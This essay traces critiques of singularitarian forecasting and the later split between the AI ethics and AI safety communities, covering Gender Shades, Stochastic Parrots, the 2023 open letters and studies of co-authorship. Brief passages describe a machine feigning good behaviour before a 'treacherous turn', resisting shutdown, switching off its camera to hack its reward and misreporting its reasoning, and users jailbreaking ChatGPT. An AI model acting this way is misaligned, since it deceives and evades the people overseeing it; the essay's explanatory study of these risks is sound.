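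Kurzweil said that software was improving too. In 1985 a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000, and by 2001 a much better one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would multiply productivity by 32 and computing power by about a billion. His figures therefore support Lanier's complaint that software was falling behind hardware.

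Kurzweil had a better answer to the charge of brittleness, which was to learn from the brain and use methods such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples so that nobody has to write out every rule. Such a system can become more complex without becoming as fragile as ordinary code. Kurzweil was right about the general direction, since the systems that later made AGI seem plausible were neural networks. But Lanier had also complained that many AI researchers no longer cared to understand how their programs worked, and neural networks strengthened that complaint.

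Lanier and Kurzweil also disagreed about trends. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), Lanier asked whether Kurzweil chose points to fit the curves he wanted. He argued that someone could draw a line from Sputnik through the Apollo programme to the then-recent failures of Mars missions and conclude that space exploration was dying, and that a dinosaur using Kurzweil's methods might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that great size is not always useful to an animal, but cheaper computing is always useful. He added that including more machines in his graphs only made the trend clearer, and that when one technology reached its limits, as vacuum tubes had, engineers moved to another.

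That is a fair defence of the graphs of computing power, but Lanier had asked whether computer science improves as fast as computers do, which graphs of prices don't measure. Kurzweil expected cheap hardware to match the brain by 2020, software to do so by about 2030, and the singularity to come in perhaps 2040 or 2050. The ten-year gap between hardware and software was his guess at how long it would take to understand intelligence.

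### Jones on the one fixed future

Jones knew the science behind some of these forecasts at first hand. According to Singularity Weblog's *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, he studied the nanoscale structure of polymers, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and from 2007 to 2009 was the senior nanotechnology adviser to one of Britain's main public funders of research. He thought transhumanists did not realise how few informed people outside their circle found the full version of molecular nanotechnology plausible.

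In October 2007, while Carrico was arguing with singularitarians, Jones posted *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* on his blog, Soft Machines. A blogger called Roko had accused him of wanting to stop people from letting their imaginations run wild. Jones replied that transhumanists had too little imagination, because they had one fixed vision of the future that was starting to look dated and could not conceive of the many other possible futures. He thought futurism was really about the hopes and fears of its own time, which was why old forecasts of flying cars looked so silly.

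Michael Anissimov had already told transhumanists to drop any attachment to a particular outcome. Jones credited him with seeing the danger but doubted that many of his allies did. In the comments, Brian Wang, who blogged about future technology, denied that there was only one vision. He listed about a dozen possible successors to the ordinary computer chip and said that many paths led to similar results. This only partly answers Jones, because a person can accept that there are many paths and still be sure of the outcome.

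Jones told Wang that a list of plausible technologies was not enough, because social and economic conditions determine whether anyone adopts them. Lanier had described a forecast that failed for similar reasons. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would do the work and every American would receive a comfortable income. Productivity kept rising, but Lanier suggested that the public had rejected nuclear power, cities had become stuck with cars and freeways, and wealth had become more unequal.

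Jones also thought that some advances, including AGI, needed conceptual breakthroughs whose nature and timing nobody could predict. On this view, futurists who put a date on AGI were treating an undiscovered idea as a scheduled engineering project. When Wang objected that some people forecast well, Jones cited failed forecasts collected by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. In 1971 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave a middle estimate of 1,600 gigawatts for generating capacity in 2000, but the actual figure was 780. Six more recent forecasts put the price of oil in 2007 at around $18 a barrel, a small fraction of the actual price.

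Wang replied that most forecasters are bad, as most baseball players are, and that it makes sense to find the few with a good record. This works for oil prices, because people forecast them repeatedly. It helps much less with predicting an idea that nobody has had yet, since skill at forecasting commodity prices may not carry over.

Jones's point about breakthroughs also counts against confident sceptics. If nobody can predict when a missing idea will turn up, sceptics have no grounds for saying it is a century away. Peter Voss had no good basis for promising human-made minds within ten years, and Carrico's basis for putting the chance of building one close to zero was little better. Jones may also have been wrong about what was missing. If more computing power and data could partly substitute for new ideas, then AGI was partly an engineering problem.

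Jones had much in common with Carrico. He called Carrico's phrase "superlative technology discourse" very useful, and a reviewer for IEET described a chapter of Jones's later book, *Against Transhumanism*, as Carrico without the insults. Readers who dislike that chapter can still learn from Jones's remarks on prediction.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann was worried about what speculation does to ethics. In *If and Then* (2007), he described a habit of starting with something that might happen and ending with something that people must do now. His clearest example is about ageing:

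1. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
2. They should settle this question soon, or they will be unprepared when the treatment arrives.
3. Anyone who doubts that research can stop ageing within a relevant period is therefore complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepted the first statement as true and legitimate. The third omits the "if", although there has been no new laboratory result. Nobody he quoted had gone quite that far. The closest was Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

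If a research programme has one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives, it is worth about as much as a sure way of saving a thousand. That may be an excellent reason to fund it, but a person who declines has not killed a million people. The accusation that they have works only if the listener treats success as certain.

Nordmann thought graphs of exponential growth often helped people forget. He cited draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through concentration. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, four years later. The minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements fit almost any forecast. Patients would reach about 22 letters a minute by 2020 if they gained the same number of bits every year, and about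 180,000 if their speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years.

Nordmann argued that ethicists who joined in the speculation also did harm, because ethical concern is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures". While they debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on movement and mood, and engineers were using radio tags to build surroundings that tracked and responded to people. New materials also received little attention, though few twentieth-century inventions had mattered more than plastics.

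Jones met Nordmann at a working group on the ethics of human enhancement near Edinburgh, where Nordmann began by saying that he was not really in favour of studying the subject. Jones reported in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann wanted, among other things, historians and statisticians to check Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and a scientific academy to report on whether atom-by-atom manufacturing was a real possibility. He also wanted scientists to distinguish in public between what the laws of nature allow and what anyone could build. Nordmann thus wanted people to examine the "if", which is roughly what Utilitarian had wanted from a survey of AI researchers.

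Nordmann thought the public had handled global warming better. People first made sure the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. This comparison may favor the singularitarians more than he intended. Those who debated the rights of uploaded minds were doing something like underwater ethics, but those who worked on Friendly AI were trying to prevent a disaster, although they lacked the kind of evidence climate scientists had that it was coming.

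Nordmann was less convincing about Bostrom. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists' argument that they deserve equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He was right that failing to rule something out is a weak reason to spend much time on it. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which now looks far less incredible than it did to Nordmann.

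### Self-improvement in place of social progress

In 2010 the left-wing American magazine CounterPunch published a more directly political critique, accusing the movement of replacing social progress with self-improvement. Nordmann had made a related point without the left-wing politics. He argued that enhancement, as its enthusiasts imagined it, would help one customer at a time, whereas railways and public health systems had extended what ordinary, frail people could do together.

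The charge fits people who hoped to buy longer lives for themselves, and Kurzweil's reply to Lanier does not fully answer it. Kurzweil expected falling prices to make new technologies almost free, as had happened with information on the web, but cheap products do not replace decisions that people have to make together. The charge fits Hughes badly, since he wanted universal healthcare and a basic income as well as enhancement. It also does not fit Friendly AI very well, since Yudkowsky wanted a machine that served all of humanity.

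### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. She argued that a terrible enough outcome can deserve preparation even when it is very improbable, because its badness matters as well as its likelihood. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, whether or not the subject was speculative.

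In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip held to the earlier position. They agreed that the ethics of nanotechnology was important but insisted that it must not turn into speculative ethics.

Roache was right about the principle, which Utilitarian had also defended against Carrico. People who slide from "if" to "then" treat an unlikely event as certain, and an ethicist who dismisses the event as incredible makes the opposite mistake of treating its probability as zero.

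Her rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone has to estimate the probability. With stakes as large as those in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", almost any probability above zero would require ethicists to drop everything else, including the patients with electrodes in their brains. As the imagined stakes grow, the answer depends more on a guess, and Nordmann's demand to check the "if" becomes more useful.

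Checking a speculative claim need not take much of the ethical concern that Nordmann considered scarce. Chalmers wanted only a hundred or so people to think about the singularity, and Nordmann gave no evidence that so few would draw concern away from present problems. Researchers later tested for this effect experimentally. Nordmann's own rule was that ethicists should scrutinize the visions behind research that was already funded. By that rule, AGI became a proper subject for ethics once companies began spending heavily to build it.

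## How AI ethics and AI safety became separate communities

By the time companies were spending heavily to build AGI, two communities were studying what AI might do to people. They had grown up separately during the 2010s and for most of that time had little reason to quarrel. In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. After going to work on safety at OpenAI, he had learned that the two communities "despise each other". The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thought this was an exaggeration, but with more truth in it than he would have liked.

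### From Friendly AI to the laboratories

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the singularitarians' main worry to readers who had never heard of the Singularity Institute. It combined the orthogonality thesis with computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that machines with almost any goal would try to stay switched on, gather resources and keep that goal. Yudkowsky had described most of these dangers years earlier, including what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", when a machine stops pretending to behave well, but Bostrom collected them in a book from a university press.

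The next step was to connect the worry to the machine learning that ordinary researchers were doing. In their history of the two fields, Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give most of the credit to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from 2016. Its first author was Dario Amodei, who had told the Singularity Institute's supporters in 2011 that "friendly" was too vague a word to be useful. Amodei and five colleagues replaced it with five problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

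- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that gets a reward for seeing no mess switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check everything the robot does.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try new ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

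A person can work on any of these problems without believing in superintelligence, which helped make the subject respectable. The name "AI safety", which came into use at about the same time, was broad enough to cover self-driving cars. But the problems become far more serious if the machine is more capable than its supervisors, and many people who worked on them had that case in mind.

AI safety also became established at the companies building the most capable systems. John Schulman, one of the paper's authors, had helped found OpenAI in 2015, and his co-authors Amodei and Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic. Many recruits to AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some were longtermists, who give great moral weight to how present actions affect the distant future.

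Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, argued for that community's position without relying on the distant future. He restated the arguments that machines could surpass human intelligence and might have goals their builders never intended, and added that nobody yet had a convincing plan for giving them the right goals. The most careful forecast of 2020 put the median date for the crucial breakthrough about thirty years away, but by 2024 many people in and around the leading laboratories expected it within ten. Häggström therefore wanted to stop calling the danger "long-term". He still accepted the longtermist argument, but thought it a needlessly roundabout way to persuade people who might themselves die.

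### From fairness research to "Gender Shades"

People in AI ethics worried about software that was already affecting decisions about jobs, loans and prison sentences. In 2016, ProPublica reported that a program for predicting which defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. The same year, computer scientists found that a widely used system for representing words completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

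Computer scientists could measure such biases, but the community also drew on scholars of race and gender, who had studied where biases come from and whom they benefit. One of their main ideas was intersectionality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989 for discrimination against Black women that investigators miss if they look at race and sex separately. Labour activists brought the community's attention to the workers who label training data for low pay, and to employees who are in effect managed by software.

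Intersectionality shaped the community's best-known experiment, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They presented their work at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

Existing collections of photographs contained too few darker-skinned people. In one that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision about each person's skin type using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted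 the upper three types as darker. This table shows the percentage of each group that the programs got wrong in spring 2017.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's program was right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but about 56 of the roughly 80 people it got wrong were darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the sample. Looking at sex or skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity, since the error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people.

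The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this possibility using the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women in that set. The two researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data. Face++, a Chinese program, had a low error rate for darker-skinned men, which also suggests that something else was involved.

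Buolamwini and Gebru's experiment tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying a suspect, and it did not show that anyone came to harm. They were worried because police were already using related software to search databases that included at least 117 million Americans. Their experiment gave AI ethics a method that did not require a company's cooperation. Outsiders could choose a group of people, measure how badly a product served them, and publish the result.

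### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru later moved to Google, where she led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. According to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*, four authors submitted a paper about the risks of large language models to the same conference in October 2020. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), reported no new experiment. It argued against making language models ever larger, based on a review of the literature that the University of Washington's news office called exhaustive (UW News, 2021).

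"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy used to train language models. By one estimate, training BERT, a fairly small model by later standards, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for the Maldivian language, Dhivehi.

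Their next concern was the training data. Some people write far more of the text on the internet than others, so even a huge collection of it does not represent everyone equally. OpenAI built the training data for its model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can make the imbalance worse. One team discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages by gay and transgender people writing about their own lives. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documenting their data and to collect no more than they could document.

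Bender and colleagues also feared "value-lock", in which a model trained on old text keeps repeating views that society has since rejected. Yudkowsky had the same worry about giving a superintelligence a fixed list of values. He hoped the machine itself could solve the problem, whereas they wanted people to choose the training data carefully and keep it up to date.

The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's most disputed claim, that a language model puts words together according to probability without understanding them. The paper argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms. It also cited experiments in which models no longer appeared to understand the test questions once researchers removed accidental clues. In the paper's view, readers supply the missing meaning because people automatically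 look for the intention behind any fluent sentence. Researchers might therefore mistake success on language tests for progress towards understanding.

This last argument applied to the systems of 2020, and most of the other arguments do not depend on it. A model can repeat prejudices and use a lot of electricity whether or not it understands anything, so a reader who rejects the comparison with parrots can still accept the proposals about data.

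Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, saying it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Gebru set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she has always said that it fired her. Two months later Google fired Mitchell, who appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The news report *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* describes all four authors as having been pushed out of Google, but Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

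Thousands of people signed a protest. Many in AI ethics concluded from the episode that a company could not be trusted to employ its own critics. A year later, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to work independently of the industry. Amodei also left OpenAI in December 2020, but he and several colleagues then started another AI company. A large part of AI safety was trying to make AI safe from inside the companies that much of AI ethics had come to see as the problem.

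In the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Gebru wrote about language models and the companies that built them, and did not particularly object to AI safety. But in December 2022, she argued in Wired that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of "AI safety".

### The letters of 2023

The quarrel became widely known on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute, and George Dyson, who had replied to Lanier's manifesto in 2000.

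Much of the letter could have come from the AI ethics community. The signatories asked whether to let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted new regulators, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute cited both "Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the first footnote.

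DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* criticised the letter that had cited the paper. As quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the statement agreed with several recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which it said "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed. But it argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds overshadowed them. It linked the institute behind the letter to longtermists who hope that humans will become posthuman and colonise space, and expressed dismay that so many computing professionals had signed. It attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" and said regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

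They were understandably annoyed that the institute cited them in support of a warning about "digital minds", because they had argued that people were wrong to see minds in language models. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4". She called ignoring harms that were already happening "a privilege that some of us don't have".

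Other critics differed from the signatories less than the headlines suggested. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, safety and the effects on work were genuine risks, but disagreed with the letter about the form they would take. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, by researchers at the New York institute Data & Society, backed DAIR and recommended the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a starting point for regulation.

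The Future of Life Institute had also left itself open to criticism. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, and that some of the signatures were fake. In its *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023), the institute blamed an early leak for the false names and said it had since checked all the prominent signatures. It added that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter.

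At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This time there were no proposals about audits or liability for critics to agree with. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the systems the statement warned about.

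Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR answered in Scientific American with a list of harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by programs that manage workers. They called these harms the real threat and extinction an imagined one. The list establishes that the present harms are real, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

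Hinton thought that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth was a more serious threat than bias, but he added that people needed to confront bias urgently. Häggström complained that Gebru and Torres, in their 2024 paper on TESCREAL, quoted the comparison but left out the remark about urgency.

Some people were already trying to work across the divide. That year Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms, as VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the White House's Blueprint, also signed it. She cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon".

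### Whose fault was the quarrel?

Häggström had expected each community to accuse the other of stealing attention, but after reading the arguments he decided that the accusations came mostly from AI ethicists. Many of them thought that talk of extinction did harm and should stop. Apart from the occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky, he found very few people in AI safety who wanted AI ethicists to be quiet. The ethicists' complaint depends on whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, which researchers have since tested.

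Häggström had signed the pause letter, and he relied on his own reading of the debate rather than a systematic count. Another, simpler reason for the difference is that AI safety was getting the headlines in spring 2023, so its advocates had little need to ask others to stop talking.

People on the safety side complain in turn that AI ethicists often ask for things like "justice" or "inclusivity" without explaining what an engineer should change. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The criticism is fair to some papers but not to "Gender Shades", whose table shows a company exactly which error rate to reduce.

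Häggström also speculated about why AI ethicists dismiss extinction. He suggested that they may have made fun of science fiction so often that they have convinced themselves, or that those who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everyone. He admitted that this was the most speculative part of his essay, but justified it by saying that AI ethicists rarely gave good arguments against the danger. His main example was a single debate, however, and Bender and colleagues had at least given a reason for doubting that language models were on the way to understanding. Like Carrico's remarks about the singularitarians' longings, Häggström's explanation also has no bearing on who is right.

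He was more persuasive about a third group, the accelerationists, who think that too much caution is the greatest danger because it would delay AI's benefits. Any two of the groups can find themselves on the same side:

- **Ethics and accelerationism.** In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, joined Yann LeCun of Meta in arguing that AI posed no existential risk.
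- **Safety and accelerationism.** Torres puts these two together because both descend from movements that hope for superintelligence. Häggström found this absurd at first. He later conceded that the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement and were still racing one another.
- **Ethics and safety.** Häggström preferred this alliance, since both communities want companies to be more careful.

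He ended with an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and drug recipes against OpenAI's wishes. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared killer machines faced the same immediate problem of AI companies being unable to control what they had built.

### Measuring the gap

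Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to check each match. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They used the keywords in each paper to determine how far it counted as safety or ethics.

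Only 609 of the papers, or 9.5 per cent, used words from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Roytburg and Miller do not give a simple baseline, but these figures imply that if the same people had chosen partners without regard to community, about 51 per cent of collaborations would have been within one community.

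The method creates part of the measured gap, so the real gap is probably smaller. It labels authors by their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not remove the problem.

They also found that the links between the communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths from one community to the other, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract gives the second figure for papers, but the results are for authors.) When the community labels were shuffled, however, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The evidence that the two communities are far apart is a little stronger.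 Only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

These figures cannot show that the two communities dislike each other. Researchers in any two specialities write mainly with their own colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair, such as computer vision and translation. They also combined all six years, so their main results don't show whether the gap widened after the letters of 2023. Their sample leaves out blogs, preprints and company reports, where much AI safety work appears. Finally, the labels describe topics, so an engineer who protects image classifiers from attack may count as a safety researcher without having thought about human extinction.

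They hardly discuss their most surprising finding, that 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. Some may have done so only in passing, but the result is odd for a field supposedly divided into two closed camps.

### Four ways of handling the division

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, described four ways in which people respond to the tension.

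| Response | What people do | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other community | Exposes hidden assumptions and interests | Personal attacks drive newcomers away |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject and "focus on the technical work" | Reduces friction for a while | Stereotypes survive because nobody examines them |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences but keep separate agendas | Keeps both sets of concerns visible | Problems that belong to both get neglected |
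| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work on shared problems | Can lead to joint tests and standards | Compromise can weaken justified criticism |

The exchange over the pause letter was mostly confrontational, although Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", did say where they agreed with the letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, and think it should start with research problems because political and moral differences are harder to settle.

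Researchers looking for shared problems compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and research institutes. Some of the two groups' interests hardly overlapped. Only the ethics researchers paid much attention to people who cannot appeal an automated decision. They also often involved affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never did. The safety researchers were alone in studying machines that tamper with their own rewards or give a false account of their reasoning.

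Both communities worried about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, deliberate misuse and systems that nobody could explain. Ethics researchers mainly wanted explanations so that someone could be held responsible after a system failed, whereas safety researchers hoped to find the fault before it failed. A method that shows why a model refused someone a loan might also help reveal a model's hidden goal, so both groups could use it without agreeing about superintelligence.

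Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers had become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. They warned that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same. Another possible reason is that both communities now study the same language models. The results show that there are problems both communities could work on, but not that doing so would reduce hostility or that bridging achieves more than confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have underrated confrontation where a compromise would let companies appear responsible without changing anything.

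### Are there still two camps?

Two years earlier, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas had called the division a "false binary" in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*. They thought that opinions about AI were too varied to fit two groups, and that there was more goodwill between the communities than the public arguments suggested. They feared that people would sort themselves into hostile sides, as had happened over climate change and Covid-19. They added that companies could exploit frightening stories about powerful AI, whether or not the stories were true.

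Bristow and colleagues suggested addressing both kinds of concern within one organisation, bringing a wide range of people into joint projects and giving the public more say. They also wanted researchers to test disputed claims by experiment and to say openly when the other side was right. Such concessions require no funding, and one from Gebru or Yudkowsky would probably persuade more people than another paper on how to bridge the divide.

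Outsiders have sometimes treated the two communities as one. In the United States, the Trump administration and its allies in industry have used "AI safety" as a label for political correctness and have dismissed worries about bias and extinction together. Some organisations now prefer the term "AI security". Being dismissed together gives the two communities a common opponent, but it may also tempt each to distance itself from the other.

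At the end of 2026, AI ethics and AI safety researchers still largely work and co-author papers separately, but the camp a researcher belongs to is a poor guide to what they think. The clearest attempt to bring the two camps together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its second conference in 2026. Roytburg and Miller presented their findings there and noted that even the association's call for papers listed safety and ethics as separate tracks.

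## Whether the later critics drew on the earlier ones

Much of what AI ethicists said about AI safety after 2020 sounds like Carrico in 2007. The early critics may only have made similar objections, they may have predicted the division between the two communities, or the later critics may have learned from them. Anyone can check the similarity by comparing the texts. A prediction would have to predate the two communities and say that people who studied present harms and people who feared a future catastrophe would become rivals. Influence is the hardest to establish, because it takes a citation, an acknowledgement, somebody's memory of having read the earlier work, or at least a phrase so odd that two people are unlikely to have come up with it independently.

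The main early critics do not seem to have predicted the split between AI ethics and AI safety. Carrico partly anticipated it in 2007, when he warned that powerful people could borrow the singularitarians' ideas in diluted form. By January 2016, he was posting that transhumanism now shaped the conventional opinions of technology's "thought leaders". He and Nordmann both complained that speculation diverted attention, but they were describing their own time. Yudkowsky, a singularitarian, came closest to drawing the later boundary when he told Hibbard in 2003 that powerful programs unable to improve themselves were not his concern. He gave no sign of expecting a rival field to form around them.

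### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

The most ambitious of the later critiques, which Gebru and Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, is the best one for judging similarity and influence. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the modern form that Ben Goertzel promoted, whose followers look forward to people spreading through space and re-engineering the universe. Rationalism means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning.

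The acronym began as a way to save space. In the 2023 discussion transcribed as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave Bostrom as an example. To introduce him properly, Torres had to explain that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, was close to Goertzel, had ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Torres then had to do the same for the next person.

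In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page presenting the paper, Gebru's institute DAIR traces the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. The first wave of eugenicists tried to change the population by influencing who had children. Some also hoped to go beyond humanity altogether. In a digest of the paper, Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley was promoting it. After genetic engineering developed in the 1970s, a second wave of eugenicists hoped to alter individuals directly. Modern transhumanism emerged from this second wave in the late 1980s. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and the next three ideologies variations on it.

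Gebru and Torres then argue that racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement therefore produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

The genealogy is strongest for transhumanism and much weaker for effective altruism, many of whose members give money for malaria nets and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Even a perfect genealogy would not show that the ideas are harmful now, just as Carrico's comparison with theology could not show whether superintelligence was coming. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the earlier attitudes survive. Torres had some evidence for this, including that leading longtermists had cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. It is harder to show that such attitudes affect the products. Buolamwini and Gebru's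 "Gender Shades" tested commercial face-analysis programs, and the programs' failures can be explained without transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres's other main argument does not depend on history. They argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, because it is supposed to do almost anything and so has no list of intended uses. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, uses the paper's word "unscoped" for such systems. By contrast, an engineer can test a program that looks for tumours by giving it scans, because its purpose is known. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

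Companies have not always defined AGI in a way that safety engineers can test. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

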